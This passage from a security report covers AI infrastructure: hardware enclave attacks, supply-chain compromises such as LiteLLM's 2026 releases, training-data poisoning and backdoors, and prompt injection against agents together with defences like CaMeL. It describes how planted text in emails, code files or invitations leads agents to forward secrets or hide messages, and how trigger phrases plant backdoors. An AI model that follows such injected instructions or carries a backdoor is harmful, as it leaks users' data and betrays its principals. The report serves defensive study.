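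With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The owner of the weights would check the signature, find it valid and send the decryption key to a machine where the attacker could read everything. The researchers showed that they could undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips in the same way, because that protection relies partly on the processor's TEE. A few weeks earlier, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had published Battering RAM, which used a device costing about $50 to defeat Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with an older type of memory.

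Both attacks require someone to open the server and insert a device, and TEE.fail also requires administrator rights on the server. An ordinary remote hacker has neither physical access nor those rights, but a dishonest cloud operator could have both, and a state might recruit a technician who does. Intel and AMD do not intend their products to stop physical attacks of this kind. Confidential computing remains a good defence against attackers who have taken over the server's software, but the customer still has to trust whoever can touch the server. Companies that adopt it to avoid trusting the cloud provider get less protection than they may expect.

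The draft SL5 standard finds further gaps in current accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on the main processor's TEE rather than on the accelerator itself. The draft calls for accelerators to block access to their memory even if an attacker controls everything else in the server. It also calls for encrypted connections between accelerators, and for tamper protection around the parts where data has to be unencrypted. Firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip, also needs protection, because an attacker who can change it can turn off the other protections.

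No current accelerator prevents what the draft calls composition attacks, in which a compromised server makes the accelerator run a series of permitted operations that reveal nothing individually but together copy out protected data. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip's firmware check that tasks arrive in an approved order, and its security doesn't depend on the main processor being trustworthy. A company can also combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak data in any sequence. It can do this without the chip maker's help, but its software becomes more complicated. Developers who want the chips to improve in time for SL5 have to influence the designs now.

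### What encrypted traffic reveals

Side channels also exist on the network, where an eavesdropper can learn something from the size and timing of messages without breaking the encryption. Chatbots are vulnerable because they usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, so the pattern of encrypted packets reflects the lengths of the words and how fast the model produces them.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or trained software to tell from encrypted traffic whether a conversation with a language model was about a chosen sensitive topic, such as money laundering. Across 28 models from major providers, it often scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic with the share of on-topic conversations it finds. The researchers estimated that with 10,000 unrelated conversations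 for every one on the topic, a more realistic ratio, the software would find 5% to 20% of the on-topic conversations for many of the models, with no false alarms.

Suppose an internet provider watches 10 million conversations, about 1,000 of them on the chosen topic. At those rates, it would identify 50 to 200 of the 1,000 without wrongly flagging any others. It wouldn't learn what the people had written, and it would have to choose the topic and train the software beforehand. This might still be useful to a government looking for dissidents, or to a competitor who wants to know what a developer's staff are asking about.

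Providers can add random padding to the packets, send several tokens at once or insert fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each of these defenses made the attack less accurate but none stopped it completely. The defenses also use more data or delay the answers. If the model is in an enclave with a strict limit on outgoing data, the provider should add the padding after the answer leaves the enclave, so that the padding doesn't count towards the limit.

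## Attacks through the build and release pipeline

In a supply-chain attack, someone compromises a supplier's software, hardware, data or service to reach the people who use it. A company that has closed every open server can still install the attacker's code itself, as part of a routine update. AI developers depend on many suppliers, because they train models on other people's text and build programs largely from other people's code. They are also suppliers, so an attacker who gets into one developer's release process can reach all its customers at once.

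### From training data to release

An AI company first collects training data, much of it from the public web. Many companies also download and adapt a model that somebody else has published. The company's engineers write software around the model using packages, which are ready-made code from public registries such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). The company keeps its own source code in a repository, often on GitHub. To make a new version, a build server fetches the source code and packages, assembles the product, signs it so that customers can check where it came from, and uploads it to a registry.

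| Step | What an attacker does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plants documents that the developer will collect | A model that misbehaves when it meets a chosen phrase |
| Downloaded models | Publishes a model with harmful code or hidden behaviour | Control of the machine that loads it, or a flaw in every product built on it |
| Software packages | Publishes a harmful version of a popular package | Passwords and keys from the machines that install it |
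| Build server | Adds code while the server assembles the product | A harmful product whose source code looks clean |
| Signing | Steals the signing key, or gets the pipeline to sign the wrong thing | Harmful software that passes customers' checks |
| Release | Uploads a version through a stolen account | A way to customers that avoids the source code and the build |

The build server is an especially good target because it often holds the keys for publishing the product and for the company's cloud storage. It also runs a lot of outside code, including test programs and security scanners, and any of these could read the keys.

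### Why reading the source code isn't enough

The classic account of this problem is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine code, which hardly anybody reads. Thompson described a compiler that recognised Unix's login program and added a secret password while translating it, so the login program's source code would show no sign of the change.

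Anyone who read the compiler's source code would still find the trick, so Thompson added a second one. A compiler is a program, and programmers usually translate each new version with the previous one. His compiler recognised its own source code and inserted both tricks into the new version. After installing this compiler once, he could delete both tricks from the source. Anyone who then used the installed compiler to translate the clean source would get another compromised compiler.

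Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would work in any program that handles other programs, and even in the hardware's built-in code, where it would be even harder to find. Few attackers need a method this elaborate, because anyone who can tamper with software between its source code and the finished product has the same advantage. Attackers did this twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, whose gateway software holds its users' keys to many AI services.

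### How attackers poisoned LiteLLM in October 2026

The October attack began with a mistake on 27 May, when an engineer put a configuration file in one of LiteLLM's public repositories. The file contained the master key to an internal platform on which the company runs AI agents. LiteLLM quickly replaced the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) quotes this account from the root-cause analysis that LiteLLM published on 23 October. The analysis replaced the company's initial suspicion that the attacker had found tokens in the logs of an exposed server.

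On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key, which nobody had revoked, to enter the agent platform. The attacker found a GitHub token there that let agents propose changes to the company's code. Agents need few permissions to do this, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights. After the March compromise, LiteLLM had adopted the principle of limiting what each package in its pipeline could access, but it had not applied that principle to the agent platform's token.

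Within minutes, the attacker used the owner's rights to run automated jobs that sent him the tokens of two engineers who could make releases. He then deleted the records of those jobs. These actions could have set off an alarm, but the stolen tokens still worked eleven days later.

On the morning of 21 October, the attacker switched off branch protection, the rules that prevent people from changing important code without review. An owner can override these rules, so they couldn't stop someone who had stolen the owner's token. He then configured the release pipeline to fetch its source from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm", which has no hyphen.

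The release approval process should also have stopped the attacker. Normally, an engineer starts a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve releases, because it wanted to publish bug fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. He may have been waiting for such a change or just been lucky.

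LiteLLM said its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0. It reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported it 27 minutes later, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23, an hour and 44 minutes after its release. Harmful Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the software, stayed up until 14:20.

The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. One company's build servers can download the same package many times a day, so this is not a count of victims. The figure also seems low for LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) cites an estimate of 23 million downloads a week, which would be about 237,000 in an hour and 44 minutes. If both figures are right and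 that period was typical, roughly four in five downloads were of other versions, probably because many users had set their systems to install a specific version.

The malicious code ran every time Python started on an infected machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM. It collected cloud passwords, browser logins, the login files of coding agents such as Claude and Codex, and the AI keys stored in LiteLLM's database. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could run with stolen Amazon cloud accounts. Martin notes that no affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

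According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, victims should not begin the cleanup by running pip, the usual tool for managing Python packages, because pip is written in Python and starting it would run the malware again. They also had to replace every password and key the infected machine could access.

### What LiteLLM had fixed after March

The company had strengthened its release process only a few months before. In March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP had reached it through Trivy, a free program that checks software for known flaws. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the attack began on 19 March, when the group changed the labels on existing versions of a Trivy component to point to a harmful release. LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains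 that the pipeline always installed the newest version without comparing it with a known fingerprint, so it installed the attackers' version.

Five days later, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, probably through a maintainer's compromised account. They didn't need to alter the public source code, and ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that it did not contain the malicious code. One user noticed the attack because a mistake in the malware made his computer run out of memory. The malware started new copies of Python, each of which started the malware again. Trend Micro argues that with better code the attackers might still have been stealing secrets unnoticed. Estimates of how long the packages were available range from around 40 minutes in G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) to about three hours according to Snyk.

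The damage became clearer in August, when the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A domain in the archive means that data connected to the company was stolen, possibly from a single engineer's machine. 24 Kanal's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026) reports that, according to the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, some of the keys still worked almost five months after the theft, although affected organisations had publicly claimed to have replaced them all.

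LiteLLM responded with a new pipeline. It released through a private repository, signed its Docker images, introduced the approver locked to an office device, and adopted PyPI's trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from a named pipeline instead of from anyone with a password. These were sensible responses to the March attack, which had bypassed the pipeline. In October, the attacker took over the pipeline itself, so the upload came from the source the registry was set to accept.

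Attackers can also get in through security products. In October 2026, attackers poisoned the installer of Tensorlake, a sandbox product, and left the sandbox untouched. The installer runs before there is a sandbox to confine it, so a customer could not have found this risk by testing the sandbox. According to a researcher quoted by ITPro, TeamPCP had chosen Trivy and similar tools because they run where valuable passwords and keys are likely to be.

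### Downloaded models

A downloaded model can be dangerous because of the file or the weights inside it. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format for storing data. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out while opening it, so loading the model can run any program the file's maker chose, while the engineer may see only a working chatbot.

Hosting services scan for such files, but scanners look for known patterns. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged as unsafe. Their makers had compressed the files in an unusual way and put the harmful instructions at the beginning. The files were broken and never loaded fully, but Python ran the instructions before it reached the damaged part.

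The better solution is a file format that can't hold executable code. Hugging Face's safetensors stores only the model's weights and a short description of how they are arranged. Companies should accept only such files where they can, and open files in older formats on an isolated machine. But some models also come with program code in separate files, and a safe format for the weights doesn't protect against that code.

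A safe file format also doesn't guarantee that the model itself will behave safely. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise behaved almost normally. It uploaded the result under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that had made the original. The lookalike name helped deceive people, and a similar trick later disguised the source of the LiteLLM release. A company can protect itself from such impersonation by checking the publisher and the file's fingerprint, but only if it trusts the original publisher. Tests on ordinary questions are unlikely to expose a model that misbehaves on one rare subject.

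### Poisoned training data

An attacker who has no access to the model may still be able to influence what it learns by poisoning its training data, which means planting examples that teach the model a behaviour its developer doesn't want. If the behaviour appears only after a trigger, such as an odd phrase, it is a backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' long-held assumption that a poisoner must control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500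 poisoned documents. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that a model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably. With 250, it worked in models of every size, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on about 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

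420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%.

If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. The researchers also found that in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

This doesn't show that 250 web pages are enough to take over a leading model. The largest model in the experiment was far smaller than today's most capable ones, and producing nonsense is a simple behaviour to teach. The researchers left open whether the same number would be enough for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Developers also train a model further before release, which may weaken or remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to write insecure code after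 a trigger, and the models kept doing so through standard safety training. But training the behaviour in directly is much easier than slipping it into a huge dataset.

The poisoner must also get the documents past the developer's filters. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed one way. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, some of which had expired. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have bought enough expired addresses to control 0.01% of two large image datasets. Developers can block content swapped in this way by storing a fingerprint of each item when they first collect it and rejecting any item that has changed since, but this doesn't help if the item was already harmful when collected.

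Reading the data may not be enough either. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, and then trained a copy of the model's original version on those lists. The copy came to prefer owls too, although the lists contained only numbers. This worked only when the two models had the same starting point, so it is a bigger concern for companies that train on their own models' output than for those that collect text from the web. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues concede that screening data for hostile content is an unsolved problem. A company that follows the rest of the draft could still bring a poisoned dataset into its most protected network.

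### What the defences would have changed

The two LiteLLM attacks make it possible to compare the usual defences. The judgements in the table are inferences from the published accounts.

| Defence | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM fixes the exact version of its build tools | Would have kept out the poisoned scanner | No effect |
| Customers fix an older version of LiteLLM | Safe | Safe |
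| Customers wait a week before updating | Safe | Safe |
| Customers check the signature | Would have helped if LiteLLM had been signing its packages | No help, because the pipeline had signed the malware |
| Customers check which repository the build used | Would have helped if there had been a record | Would have revealed the lookalike |
| Someone rebuilds LiteLLM from its public source and compares | Would have shown a difference | Would have shown a difference |
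| A device-locked account approves releases | No help, because the attackers uploaded directly | Might have blocked the release |
| LiteLLM revokes exposed keys at once | Would have helped only if it had known about the scanner | Would have stopped the attack at the start |

**Pinned versions.** Pinning a package means telling a system to install one exact version instead of the newest. In March, this protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which pinned its packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. The pin should name the file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, because a version label can be moved to a different file, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's labels. A fingerprint only guarantees that the file hasn't changed, so if the pinned version is harmful, every machine that uses the pin will install it.

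Pinned software also goes out of date. SC Media (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM in April 2026 within 36 hours of its disclosure. An expert it quotes put the average in 2025 at 23 days. A company that waits a week before every update would have avoided both poisoned releases but left the April flaw open for more than five days after attackers began to use it. A better policy is to delay ordinary updates but install important security fixes quickly, after checking them by hand because an attacker can describe a poisoned release as an urgent fix.

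Waiting also relies on someone else to find the problem. If every customer had waited a week, no computer would have crashed on the first day in March and exposed the problem. Security firms that examine new packages as they appear reduce this worry, and Upwind's quick report in October is encouraging, but quieter malware could go undetected until the delay is over.

LiteLLM plans to start sending fixes for its most serious flaws privately to organisations that use its new private registry before publishing them, because attackers with AI agents can work out a flaw from its public fix before users have upgraded. LiteLLM says all fixes will still become public. Users of the public version will wait longer for these fixes, and an attacker who becomes a customer of the private registry will see them early.

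Companies can reduce their exposure to compromised packages by installing fewer of them. In May 2026, attackers published harmful versions of more than 170 packages, including the official Python package of Mistral, a French AI developer. LiteLLM was not affected because it sends requests to Mistral's service directly and had never needed the package.

**Signatures and provenance.** To sign a release, a publisher computes the file's fingerprint and uses a secret key to mark it in a way that anyone can verify. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this exact file, but not that the holder knew what was in it. Since November, LiteLLM has used keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity and gets a certificate that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent key to steal. This is an improvement, but it would not have stopped the October release, because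 the attacker controlled the pipeline and didn't need to steal its key.

Provenance is more useful here. It is a signed record of how a build server made a file, including the repository and source version it used. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public framework, grades such records. At its first build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service must sign it. At the third, the service must also keep each build from interfering with others or reaching the signing secret.

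Help Net Security reports that the build record for LiteLLM's Docker image named the lookalike repository. A customer whose software compared that name with the correct one would have rejected the image automatically, while one who checked only that the record's signature was valid would have accepted it. But a build record shows where code came from, not whether it is harmless. With the owner's rights, the attacker could probably have put his code in the real repository, and the record would have been correct, though someone would have been more likely to notice the code there.

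**Reproducible builds.** A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code and tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Several independent parties can then rebuild a release and compare fingerprints. In both LiteLLM attacks the public source was clean, so a rebuild from that source would not have matched the poisoned package. Making builds reproducible takes work, because they often include the time of day or list files in an unpredictable order. Comparing rebuilds also doesn't reveal malicious code in the source itself.

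It also fails against Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same compromised compiler. David A. Wheeler (2005) published a remedy called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file is identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source. Any difference needs an explanation. To avoid detection, an attacker would have had to put a matching backdoor in the unrelated compiler as well.

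No one can realistically check a large AI model this way. Repeating the training would cost about as much as the first run, and the processors usually add numbers in a slightly different order each time, so the weights would not match exactly. A developer can sign a record of the data and code it used, but outsiders have to trust its claim that this data and code produced the weights.

**Separate approvers.** LiteLLM's two-person approval failed in October because an owner's stolen token led to both engineers' tokens. An account locked to a device in an office is much harder to copy. Even that might not have stopped someone with the owner's rights, who may be able to change the approval rule itself. The company should therefore keep control of the rule away from everyday accounts and give every temporary exception an end date. People are most likely to ask for an exception when they are in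 a hurry.

**Revoking keys.** Deleting a published key doesn't make it secret again. Automated programs constantly search GitHub for new keys, and GitHub can keep a replaced version available to anyone who knows its identifier. The only remedy is to revoke the key so that it stops working. Like LiteLLM, Elon Musk's company xAI failed to do this. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes a key that an xAI employee had published on GitHub, which gave access to at least 60 private and specially trained models. The security firm GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March 2025, and the key still worked on 30 April.

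In both cases somebody knew about the leak early, but the response stopped before the last step. Companies delay partly because replacing a key can break the programs that use it, and nobody may remember which programs do. A list of where each key is used lets them replace it quickly. Whoever is responsible should then try the old key and treat the leak as open until the system rejects it. If the key worked for any time after the leak, they also have to look for accounts and tokens that a thief may have created in that period.

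## Attacks through what an AI agent reads

An attacker who can't steal a login, break into a server or tamper with a software release can still plant instructions in something the agent may read, such as an email, a product review or a web page. This is called prompt injection. The attacker needs no account, and the agent does the damage with permissions its user gave it for other purposes.

### Why a model that refuses can still be turned

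Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but an injected request is often harmless in itself. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent email. One message, which looks like marketing, contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Users routinely ask assistants to mark emails as read, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has no reason to refuse this one. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

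To resist instructions planted in what it reads, the model would have to keep track of who wrote each sentence, which is hard because it receives everything as one stream of tokens. The agent's software puts the developer's instructions and the user's request into a list of messages and runs the model. When the model outputs a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result, such as the text of an email, to the same list and runs the model again. Labels can mark where the user's words end and the email begins, and training can teach the model to give the email less authority, but nothing prevents the model from following instructions in the email.

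A blanket rule to ignore instructions in files would break many useful tasks. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives the example of a user who wants a coding assistant to find a popular Python project and set it up. If an attacker has added a line to the project's description telling AI assistants to download and run a program, the assistant may do so. But the user does want the assistant to follow the setup steps in that same description.

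David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that security engineers misjudge prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, which they have already solved. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website pastes a visitor's words into an SQL command, the visitor can type a command of his own and the database will run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's words separately, so the database never treats the words as a command.

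A language model has no separation between instructions and data to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden text are both part of the prompt. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He advises companies to reduce its likelihood and impact, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

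His argument describes current models and leaves open whether someone could build one that separates instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research question, along with how to define that separation. It also points out that separation would not be enough, since false data can mislead an agent without containing any instruction.

Developers' own researchers largely agree with the NCSC. In a November 2026 report from Google DeepMind, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues call prompt injection "quite far from solved" and suggest that defences should not rely on hardening the model alone. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also call for protections outside the model.

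### Training and filtering against a persistent attacker

Researchers used to test defences with a fixed list of known attacks, which shows little about how they hold up against a determined adversary, who will change the text until it works. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore attacked 12 published defences adaptively. They tried a text, scored how close it came to the goal, altered the most promising versions and tried again. For some defences an AI model proposed the changes, and for others the researchers trained an attacking model by trial and reward. They also held a competition with more than 500 people.

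Ten of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop prompt injection:

| Type of defence | Examples | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks which text to trust, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% for both |
| Training | StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested for StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
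| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Tests in secret whether the text changes the model's behaviour | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The remaining two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers. Attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time.

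Most of the 12 defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original tests; for MetaSecAlign, for example, the rate was 2%. The filters failed partly because many of the successful attacks read like ordinary office notices, such as a reminder about company policy. A filter strict enough to catch these would also block a lot of genuine mail.

Nasr and colleagues made the attacks easier by setting no tight limit on computing power and by letting their automated attack on the filters see each filter's confidence score. But human attackers needed neither the scores nor the computing power. On a selected set of scenarios, people together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The researchers tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the percentages for each defence can't be used to rank them. They still consider filters useful against careless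 attackers.

### Results on newer models

The best models have become much harder to fool. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition for Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its final answer. In all, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

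These rates reflect how hard it is to find an attack, and an attack succeeds far more often once it has been found. When the organisers reran attacks that had worked on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attackers broke even Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and the 44 attacks the organisers kept from those successes worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which model his target uses therefore has reason to develop his attacks on the most robust one.

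The competition made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice. Participants could read the conversation before the attack and knew which action to aim for. Most of the models also ran without the step-by-step reasoning that newer ones use. Reasoning seemed to help the one model that the organisers tested with and without it.

By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competitions succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to Kurakin and colleagues. These attacks are fixed texts, so the researchers built an adaptive attacker. It consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and look at one another's best attempts. Each agent can test up to 20 texts per scenario, for a total of up to 320. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted the attacks when the attacking agents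 ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model.

| Model under attack | Held out for 150 attempts | Held out for the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is clearly the most robust, but attacks still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios within 320 attempts. An attacker can make that many attempts, especially if he can buy the same product and practise on his own account, where the victim's security team won't see the failures.

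When the researchers used the weaker Flash models as attackers instead, Argon withstood 150 attempts in each of the 100 scenarios. The defending model was the same, so the difference came entirely from the attacker. A company whose agent passes a security test may have to repeat the test as soon as a better model is available.

The experiment probably overstates the risk in real use, for two reasons. The attackers only had to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor. A model that does this might still refuse to forward passwords. Google also switched off the defences that normally surround its models. In a separate test with those defences on, a weaker attacker limited to 25 attempts succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

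Defenders can't rely on the model to flag attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average with no defence in place, and no model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time. There is also little evidence about the ways companies increasingly use agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and found that the experiments concentrated on single agents, with few tests of long-running tasks or complex groups of agents. Better evidence may come from a three-week bounty for attacks on commercial agent products, which the developer Reflection calls the most realistic such challenge so far in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

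### Enforcing the rules outside the model

Security researchers who treat the model as an untrusted component put a separate program, called a reference monitor, between it and everything it can affect. The monitor checks each requested action against a written policy and blocks whatever the policy forbids, whether the model made the request because of an attack, a mistake or a goal of its own.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines 11 real attacks to show what such a monitor would have to catch. In one, an instruction planted in a web page or document got into the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in requests for an invisible image. In another, an instruction in a code file made Claude Code read secret keys and send them out through ping, a command for checking network connections. Claude Code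 asked for approval before running many commands that could send data, but its makers had listed ping as safe.

In all 11 attacks, information went somewhere it should not have. A monitor that only decides which tools an agent may use can miss this, because an agent allowed to send email can send the wrong information to the wrong person. A monitor therefore also has to track where data came from.

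### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, before anyone has opened an email or a web page.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. Text that comes back from a tool can't add a line.
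3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a second, "quarantined" model reads the text. This model has no tools and can only fill in the value that the plan asks for.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may see it. A value calculated from several others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a checker compares the labels with the policy. If the policy forbids the call, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

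Both models can be ordinary language models, and what they read can fool either one. The protection comes from limiting what each can read and do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a plain sandbox. If the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still send out secrets in a plausible email, whereas CaMeL can check where the email's contents came from. The paper also criticises the use of a restricted form of Python for the plans, because features of that language make it hard to prove what a plan will do, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

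Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat. They reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84%.

Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but show that agents using it often fail to complete their tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL and a related design called DRIFT mostly kept the success rate of adaptive attacks below 3%, compared with 34.7% for an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash. But with these designs, several models completed fewer than half of their tasks even when nobody was attacking. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports that CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on, but became much less useful. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded on one model. The fixed plan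 therefore isn't enough by itself, and much of the security depends on how well the policy is written.

Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one was a scoring error because the benchmark counted an honest quotation from a hotel review as an attack. In the other, the user asked the agent to carry out a payment described in a document, which the attacker had changed. CaMeL's designers exclude such cases because the user has told the agent to obey the document.

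CaMeL also needs preparation, because the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's answer before seeing one, and so must know the answer's format. Tool descriptions often omit the format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, describes adding the formats as a modest one-time job. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents another competing defence, found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters.

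### An assistant reads a hostile invitation

Such a design can stop attacks like this invented one. Dana's assistant has access to her mail, calendar and contacts. She asks it to email her free times for tomorrow to her colleague Priya. A stranger has sent Dana a calendar invitation for tomorrow morning. Its description says that assistants preparing for the meeting must find any recent password-reset emails and forward them to the organiser.

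When an ordinary agent opens the calendar, the stranger's text goes into the same list of messages as Dana's request. If the model follows the instructions in that text, the agent searches the mailbox and forwards the emails, which it has permission to do. It then sends Priya the free times and tells Dana that it has finished.

With a design like CaMeL, the privileged model has already written a plan to fetch tomorrow's events, extract their start and end times, work out the gaps, look up Priya's address and send her the result. The plan doesn't include searching the mailbox, so the stranger's text can't make the agent search it. The instruction may affect the quarantined model, but that model can only return times. At worst, the times are wrong and Priya suggests a meeting when Dana is busy.

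The protection depends heavily on what Dana asks for. Suppose the policy allows email only to addresses she typed or keeps in her contacts.

| Dana's request | What the stranger can still achieve |
|---|---|
| Email Priya my free times | Wrong times in the email |
| Summarise tomorrow's invitations | A misleading summary, for example with a fraudulent phone number for the meeting |
| Send our agenda to everyone listed in the invitation | Nothing unless Dana agrees, because the addresses came from the stranger and the checker stops the email |
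| Do whatever the invitation asks | Potentially anything the policy allows, because Dana has handed the plan to the stranger |

In the third case, the protection depends on Dana's attention, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them by habit. A stricter policy could allow calendar data to go only to people who can already see the calendar. That would protect Dana's privacy, but it would also block the email to Priya, which Dana explicitly asked for.

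### What current open-source agents enforce

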